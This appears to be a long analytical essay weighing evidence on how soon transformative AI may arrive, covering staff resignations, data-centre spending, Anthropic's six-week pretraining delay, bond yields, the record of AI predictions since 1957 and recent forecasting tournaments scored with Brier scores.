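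Jacob Coxon gave up his equity when he resigned from Anthropic, which is better evidence of what he believes than any interview could be. It is weaker evidence that he is right, because he could be sincere and mistaken. People also leave jobs because they are exhausted, have quarrelled with colleagues or want a public role. Anthropic has about 5,000 employees, and if one in a thousand would resign in protest each year even if its technology were no great danger, about five such resignations a year would be normal. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months. Several departures are harder to attribute to one person's temperament, but newspapers don't report on the thousands of employees who stay.

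Signing a statement is a smaller sacrifice than resigning. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. One signatory wrote that the companies were "very close to AI that can exceed even the best people" on almost every measure of intelligence. The signatories kept their jobs and shares. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic spoke approvingly of some of its own senior leaders signing a letter of this kind, so its staff can hardly have feared that signing would hurt their careers. The statement is still good evidence that worry about rapid progress is common inside the companies, and better evidence of this than a single resignation would be.

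### Spending on data centres

The largest technology companies are spending far more on AI than any employee could give up. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and the June 2026 forecast for the year was $755 billion. That forecast is about 2.4 per cent of US economic output, although some of the money goes abroad. Telecommunications spending peaked at about 1.5 per cent in the late 1990s.

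Wachter and Wachter use the companies' spending to infer what the companies must believe. They argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow in line with spending, and they assume that the last dollar invested just breaks even. In their model, a profit-seeking company wants equipment in proportion to how productive it is, so a surge in spending implies a jump in productivity. The spending projected up to 2027 implies that the AI sector becomes about 2.7 times as productive.

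This would be a remarkable boom, but much less than a singularity. By itself, the jump adds about 5 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030. The paper's most dramatic scenario adds 58 points, but it depends on further jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter set the probability of those jumps at 50 per cent a year for two years to express the greatest possible uncertainty, rather than deriving it from the spending. They justify considering such jumps partly by citing the industry's own forecasts. Anyone using the spending to check those forecasts should therefore rely on the 5-point figure, not the 58.

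Even the lower figure assumes that companies spend because they expect AI to be profitable. As Beckert's work on competition suggests, they may also spend because they fear being left behind. Suppose a company has a business worth $2 trillion that it would lose if AI succeeded and it had not invested. Spending $200 billion to protect that business makes sense if the chance that AI succeeds is above 10 per cent. Its managers could therefore approve the data centre while thinking that AI will probably disappoint. They may also be spending other people's money. The Chinese financial site JRJ reported in August 2026 that companies including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds so far that year, more than twice as much as in all of 2025.

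The spending is still better evidence than a speech, because the companies would lose hundreds of billions of dollars if demand for AI collapsed. It rules out that their managers privately think AI is worthless. But a company that expects AI to become as useful as electricity would build much the same data centres as one that expects superintelligence, so the spending can't show which of the two its managers expect.

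### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic needed time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

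If a lead of a few months is worth billions of dollars, a company that expected nothing dangerous from its next model would be reluctant to give up six weeks of that lead. That makes the delay look like a costly signal that the company did expect danger. In June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated way to slow AI development, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told reporters that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The delay is some evidence against that view.

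The less the delay cost Anthropic, the weaker it is as evidence, and there are several reasons to think it cost little. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved its computers to the later stages of training anyway. Anthropic is also short of computing power, which makes postponing a large job less costly. Investors did not seem to mind either. Nolan reported that the shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, or some $70 billion on a market value of about $1 trillion. But rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the preceding weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

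The six-week delay also seems to have done very little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect with a model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median postponement of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. Its staff can keep testing ideas with existing models and use the results when the big training run starts.

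However, the estimate of two to three days is about how much safer the delay makes the world, while the delay's value as a signal depends on what it cost Anthropic. A company that sacrificed a great deal of revenue for a measure that turned out to be nearly useless would still have shown that it was worried.

Anthropic took two other steps at the same time that may be more informative. It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to work on safety and security, and Nolan reports that it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. While they do this work, they can't build the next model. The company also said it would wait 14 days before using a significantly more capable new model to develop later ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the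 full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the delay to superintelligence at 37 days, but they also used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two estimates aren't independent. Anthropic has called the 14-day wait an experiment and can end it at any time.

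Outsiders also have to take most of this on trust. When AI companies slowed some of their work earlier in the autumn, Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. If those evaluators confirmed that the company's computers would otherwise have been pretraining a new model in December, the delay would be much stronger evidence of what its leaders believe.

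### What bond investors seem to expect

People who buy government bonds have no AI company to promote, and they lose money if they misjudge the future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real (after-inflation) interest rates should therefore show whether investors expect AI to transform the world. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save today and may prefer to borrow, while those who expect humanity to be extinct by then have no reason to save. Either expectation makes fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

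The simplest version of the argument is a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The term ρ measures how much people prefer having things now rather than later, and fear of extinction raises it, while σ measures how willing people are to shift their spending from one year to another. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1 per cent and σ at 1. Growth of 1 per cent a year then gives a real interest rate of 2 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent, their threshold for transformative AI, gives 31 per cent.

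Rates would move even if investors were not certain. On the same assumptions, if they saw a one-in-five chance of 30 per cent growth in a given year and otherwise expected 1 per cent, the real rate for that year should be nearly 7 per cent.

Chow and colleagues prefer bonds to shares as evidence because share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth would raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and the prospect of extinction would lower share prices further. Using surveys covering 89 countries, the researchers also found that real interest rates have tended to be higher when professional forecasters expected faster growth. That pattern was found at ordinary rates of growth and might not hold at 30 per cent a year.

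In an earlier blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the markets were badly wrong.

Rates are no longer so low. In August 2026 JRJ reported that the real yield on 30-year US government bonds had passed 3 per cent, close to its highest since the 2008 financial crisis, while expected inflation had stayed at about 2.4 per cent. But a real rate of 3 per cent corresponds to quite ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year in Chow and colleagues' formula.

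Analysts also disagree about how much of the rise has to do with AI:

- Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, linked it to heavy borrowing by both AI companies and governments. Borrowing on that scale can push up rates whether or not AI works.
- The bank ING credited AI with about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, mostly because investors expected faster growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Inflation and government deficits mattered more.
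- Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, described a day in October when the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points, despite high inflation figures that would normally have raised it.
- Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, noted that yields hardly moved when AI shares slumped in early November, and concluded that government deficits were the real cause.

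A day or a week of trading is too little to settle this, because other news always arrives at the same time. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) therefore averages over many events. In the first version, which covered models released in 2023 and 2024, long-term yields fell around the releases. The July 2026 update covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields again fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

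To see whether this could be luck, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. For the 15 trading days before and after each release, chance alone would produce such a large movement about 4 per cent of the time, after allowing for the number of different bonds they tested. With 30 days on each side, the figure was 13 per cent, so the longer-lasting effect is less certain.

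The falls in yields also seem to be related to AI itself. Andrews and Farboodi checked how the median Metaculus forecast date for AGI changed around each of the 30 releases. The date moved closer around 17 of them, and yields fell mainly around those.

The Ramsey rule implies the opposite. Taken at face value, this result means that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth, or made them think that extinction and limitless abundance were both less likely. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. The profits from AI may go to shareholders, while people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more. Wealthy shareholders may put their gains into bonds, or faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

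Economists had already raised objections to the simple argument. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues acknowledge that if AI creates new goods that people badly want, even people who expect to be rich will keep saving to buy them. Uncertainty also encourages saving. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth averages about 7 per cent a year, yet the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because people cannot be sure the boom will continue.

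The economist Caleb Maresca has reached opposite conclusions about AI and interest rates in two papers. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), he found that expecting transformative AI could push interest rates up well before it arrived. In his later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe rate falls to near zero.

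If interest rates could go either way before a transformation, then neither the low rates of 2023 nor the higher rates of 2026 is much evidence for or against one. Andrews and Farboodi's result is more useful, because it suggests that bond investors react when AI improves. But Andrews and Farboodi count AI as transformative if it has a large and lasting effect on living standards, which would take much less than superintelligence. Investors could take that possibility seriously and still think superintelligence within five years very unlikely.

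## The missed predictions of 1957 to 2020

Experts have promised thinking machines for about seventy years, and many people who remember this dismiss singularity forecasts without asking who profits from them. They argue that confident forecasts of human-level AI have been wrong for decades, so the new ones are probably wrong too. This kind of reasoning is often sensible, since a builder who has finished six kitchens late will probably finish the seventh late. Whether it works for AI depends on what the early forecasters said and whether the forecasts people remember are typical.

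### The famous cases

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, gave a lecture at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. He had written it with his colleague Allen Newell, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the lecture's four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics valued. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

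Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. When the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as important, but OpenAI's Astra model had certainly fulfilled it by August 2026. The music prediction is harder to score, because Simon said in 1957 that a competent judge already found one computer's compositions "aesthetically interesting".

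In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He had a point about the direction of progress, but his dates would have badly misled anyone who planned around them.

The press made bigger promises in July 1958 about the perceptron, psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's machine for learning from examples. The *New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which funded the work, expected such machines to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce themselves and be conscious. The first one able to read and write was due in about a year. Five days later the newspaper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*. The actual machine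 was a room-sized grid of 400 light sensors that sorted images.

Simon's most quoted forecast is that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". He wrote it in 1960, so the deadline was 1980, but people often date it from his book *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965), which would make the deadline 1985. No such machine existed in either year.

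Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. Simon went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in jobs that machines do better. If a machine is a hundred times better than a person at bookkeeping and twice as good at digging, its owner should use it for bookkeeping and have the person dig. So the context softens Simon's claim about employment much more than his claim about machines.

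The most extreme forecast appeared in a 1970 Life article about a robot called Shakey. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years, or between 1973 and 1978. Minsky reportedly added that its powers would be "incalculable" a few months later. No such machine had been built by 1978, and Minsky vehemently denied having made the prediction.

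Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe Minsky, who disputed the quotation Darrach attributed to him. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that Darrach had never seen a demonstration and that many of his quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Critics can instead cite Minsky's 1967 book, in which he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, that forecast failed in 1997.

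In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Five years later hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists. Hinton's advice assumed that hospitals would no longer need radiologists once AI could read scans, but radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors, so hospitals could still need them even if he was right about the scans.

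### How the field lost its funders' trust

Disappointed funders cut support for the whole field, including researchers who had promised nothing. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none was likely to do so soon. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the US government then cancelled all its funding for machine translation.

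In Britain, the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's opinion of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His survey appeared with replies from four other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill found respectable progress in automating practical tasks and in using computers to study the brain, although both had often fallen short of expectations. He was much harsher about building robots that imitate people, which researchers justified as a bridge between those two areas. He argued that without this bridge, AI was a mix of engineering and biology rather than a coherent field.

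An editor's introduction to the report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. The British government stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA also cut its spending on AI at about this time. Historians often call this period the first "AI winter", but they disagree about how severe it was. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who wrote a history of the field, calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and says that the promise of useful applications kept total funding up.

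AI researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" themselves, as a warning. By 1984 companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One that configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the researcher Drew McDermott opened a panel by describing "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in the field for more than a few years. They feared that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. McDermott urged them to prevent an "AI Winter" by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

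Patrick Winston of MIT had explained to *Fortune* two years earlier how such expectations build up. When money was scarce, he said, researchers found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". A second winter still began in the late 1980s, as companies lost interest in expert systems.

The collapse of the 1980s AI boom is weaker evidence against forecasts of human-level AI than it may seem. Muehlhauser concludes that the boom was mostly about selling narrow, useful programs. Investors had mostly lost money on those products rather than on a promise of thinking machines. The forecasts he examined include only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and none of them had much to do with expert systems.

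### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives a broader view of forecasters' record than a few famous failures can. It draws on a literature search by two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), who found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the stated year if the forecaster gave one with a 50 per cent chance. He had to judge what forecasters meant by phrases such as "during this century".

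The predicted dates tended to be 16 to 25 years away. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34 per cent) and 13 of the other 33 (39 per cent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A popular explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem important but may fall after she has retired. I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, fits the pattern. In 1959, 1962 and 1970 he guessed dates about 20, 16 and 24 years ahead.

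Armstrong and Sotala also tested the cynical theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the theory has little support.

People often cite the study for a further result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. That result came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction *relied* on expert authority. Good, Kurzweil and at least three others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the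 kind of person who made them:

| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but their predictions no longer look alike. AGI researchers were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away. This could be because they knew more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Armstrong still sees a preference for that range in every group except "others", but it is much weaker among ordinary AI researchers than the original paper suggested.

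If forecasters keep naming dates about twenty years away, they are probably not learning much from events. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* treats the similarity between old and newer predictions as weak evidence of this. Armstrong and Sotala's explanation is that experts judge well when they repeat similar tasks and quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years gets no such feedback. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known predictions in detail and again found that experts were generally overconfident.

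### Whose mistakes people remember

Muehlhauser found that the early hype came from a few prominent people. Most early AI papers did not predict when machines would match people. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI produced much less dramatic forecasts than Darrach's story. Only 27 per cent expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50.

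Some eminent people were openly cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of reading, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits that he wrote this with hindsight, and he used to run MIRI, which takes rapid progress in AI seriously, but the survey results don't depend on his judgement.

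Bold failures are easier to remember than modest forecasts. AGIRecord, an anonymous online catalogue, lists Simon and Newell's chess prediction with its date, its deadline and the reason it was wrong. Shannon's remark has no deadline, so nobody would think to list it. Even the collection of 95 predictions is a biased sample. In a version with one entry per person, Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created, so the researchers may have collected the forecasts that were easiest to find.

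Sceptics made mistakes too, but people quote those mistakes less often. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". This was true at the time, as RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) notes, but two years later a program beat him. Muehlhauser still finds most of Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods impressively accurate. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, Lighthill expected researchers to abandon his bridge category, which included building general-purpose robots, within 25 years. Researchers were still building such robots in 1998.

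The sceptics' most damaging mistake may have concerned the perceptron, an early neural network. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks could not perform certain tasks, and funding for such research soon fell to almost nothing. Olazaran, a sociologist who studied the controversy, argues that the official verdict that researchers had to abandon neural networks owed much to the rise of a rival approach to AI. Research on neural networks revived in the late 1980s, and today's language models are neural networks.

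### What a run of failures can show

A correct forecast may follow many wrong ones. Suppose someone has predicted every year since 1960 that human-level AI will arrive within twenty years, and it arrives in 2030. Her fifty forecasts from 1960 to 2009 are wrong, and those from 2010 onwards are right. In 2009, her record looks the same as that of someone who has promised a perpetual motion machine every year.

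A forecaster who says AI will arrive "within twenty years" whether or not it is true has a useless method, as her record shows. Her forecast has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a listener should estimate the chance of AI from other evidence and should not lower his estimate because of what she said.

The fifteen failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection also provide less evidence than fifteen separate tests would. Nearly all of them failed because nobody built human-level AI in the twentieth century. If someone had built it in 1975, most of them would have come true together.

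The long wait for human-level AI is some evidence that the problem is hard. People who know nothing else about the subject can turn the wait into a probability with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If the count starts in 1956, when AI became a field of research, the chance that human-level AI arrives in the five years after 2026 is about 7 per cent.

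But the rule performs badly when people have other evidence. At the end of 1996, after forty years of failure, it would have given computers about a 2 per cent chance of beating the world chess champion the next year. Deep Blue had already won a game against Kasparov that February, though it lost the match, and anyone who had watched it play would have put the chance much higher. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997.

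The record is a better guide to how far forecasters misjudge time. Beating the world chess champion took computers four times as long as Simon and Newell expected. In October 2026, Hassabis forecast AGI in two to three years. If he were wrong by the same factor, AGI would arrive between 2034 and 2038. One case can't support a general rule, though, and there are few others. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field still has too few forecasts with known outcomes to measure how accurate its methods are.

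## How optimists and sceptics have scored since 2021

Forecasters now make many more predictions about AI that name a date and a probability, and some of their deadlines have passed since 2021. Optimists have mostly predicted AI's abilities more accurately than sceptics have, although several company leaders named dates that were too early. There are fewer results so far for predictions of how fast AI changes work and daily life, and neither side has done clearly better on those.

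### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They included experts in one of these subjects and superforecasters, people whose probability forecasts had been accurate in past tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

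Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students, by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard that month.

The Brier score measures how far off such forecasts are. It is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts scored (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84. Both groups did much worse than a forecast of 50 per cent, which scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

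One question is not enough to judge a forecaster. If a superforecaster gives a 2.3 per cent chance to each of 43 unrelated events, she should expect about one of them to happen. If one does, her average Brier score is an excellent 0.02, even though she scored 0.95 on that event.

Forecasters also underestimated how well language models would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Across these three questions and the Olympiad one, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and experts gave 24.6 per cent. All four results came from better language models, so these aren't four separate mistakes. They still show that both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and that superforecasters were further off.

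The same people were too optimistic about green technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The forecasters underestimated software but overestimated equipment that has to be built and installed, so they weren't simply cautious about all new technology.

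Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, but the result should still worry anyone who relies on an expert's intuition about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether accurate forecasters hold particular views about the long run. It found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the risks by 2100, so knowing who was right about the Olympiad cannot yet settle the argument about superintelligence. If the best forecasters had been the most worried about human extinction, other people would have had some reason to worry too.

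### What a panel of experts expects

The institute's monthly expert panel, LEAP, began in June 2025. Its 339 members include leading computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Most of them reject the company leaders' forecasts of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but they still expect a great deal of change. The median expert thought that AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024.

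Murphy and colleagues found only small, rarely statistically significant differences between how fast computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers expect AI to progress. The large gap is between a few company leaders and nearly every kind of expert, including those in their own industry. But only about a quarter of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the finding is weak evidence of what people who see unreleased models expect.

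The panel's most quoted figure, 23 per cent, is a prediction of the share of panellists who will say that progress by 2030 was "rapid", but it is quoted as the chance of rapid progress. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 per cent of her colleagues to call it rapid, should answer 23 per cent. After critics pointed out the difference, the institute changed the wording of its paper to describe a predicted share of panellists.

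Critics also objected that panellists had no option below the "slow" scenario, in which AI can already do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. One of the paper's authors replied that panellists who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match. That is true, but it means the 28 per cent average for "slow" covers everything from stagnation to fairly impressive progress.

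In April and May 2026 the panel gave dates for AGI, which the institute defined as AI that outdoes strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives a rough overall chance of 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, but he defines it differently.

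One forecast from the same survey already looks too slow. METR also tracks the length of software tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged.

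The median expert also expected AI to take until 2030 to reach eight hours. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. METR's better-known measure, which covers tasks that AI completes half the time, has recently doubled every three to four months. If the stricter measure doubles at the same pace, it will pass eight hours about four to six months after Mythos. That is only an extrapolation, and METR's measurements have become less precise as models outgrow its tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they track are "getting harder to measure".

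Between the panel's first survey and the one in spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much.

### Two Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. In August and September that year, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, another. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040.

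The first solution came less than a year after that survey closed. On 8 September, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for how fluids flow can sometimes "blow up". Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had also been working on the equations, clashed with OpenAI over the result. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams notes that others have since verified that proof independently.

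The experts' 10 per cent may still earn an excellent score. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the Clay institute first requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if a journal had published the Navier–Stokes proof on the day OpenAI announced it, the wait would last until September 2028, so the official answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no".

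| Forecast for 2027 | Brier score if the September 2026 solution counts | Brier score if Clay has recognised nothing by then |
|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert: 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Dan Mayland, superforecaster: 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |

Mayland, who also works on LEAP, chose 2 per cent because he had read the rules, so the right-hand column is the fair one for him. But neither good score is evidence that AI was bad at mathematics. He gave 40 per cent for 2030, about twice the panel's figure. The answer under the rules could still be "no" then, since the Clay institute took more than seven years to award its only prize so far. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute called the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and defended the "unhurried nature" of its process.

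The optimists and sceptics on this question differed over how much weight to give company leaders' statements. In January 2025 Hassabis said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Many of LEAP's high forecasters cited this as evidence, while the low forecasters generally didn't mention it or dismissed company pronouncements. One expert cited the Clay institute's president, who said that June that "we're very far away" from AI saying anything serious about these problems.

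Hassabis's deadline fell in about July 2026. He was roughly right about the timing, but a different company from the one he expected achieved the result, two months after the deadline. The Clay institute's president was proved wrong within fifteen months. Mayland told his interviewer that part of his job was deciding "whether the CEO of Google DeepMind is a serious person or not", and he gave Hassabis's remark a lot of weight. In this case, experts who dismissed the remark because of its source lost useful information.

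Forecasters elsewhere also underestimated the pace of progress. The median answer to a question that Metaculus (2024) opened that October was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. The question requires the AI to work independently and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed journal, so Alpöge's work with Claude may not count.

### The company leaders' deadlines

Leaders' forecasts are harder to score than tournament forecasts because leaders seldom give probabilities. Musk did in December 2024, when he put the chance that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100 per cent. If it doesn't, his Brier score for that forecast will be close to the worst possible.

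The scope of other forecasts is unclear. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve, but he didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant the whole software industry, he was clearly wrong about September 2025. The most favourable test is his own company, Anthropic, which reported that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's new code in May 2026, two months after the second deadline. That could mean 90 per cent, but it is probably not "essentially all".

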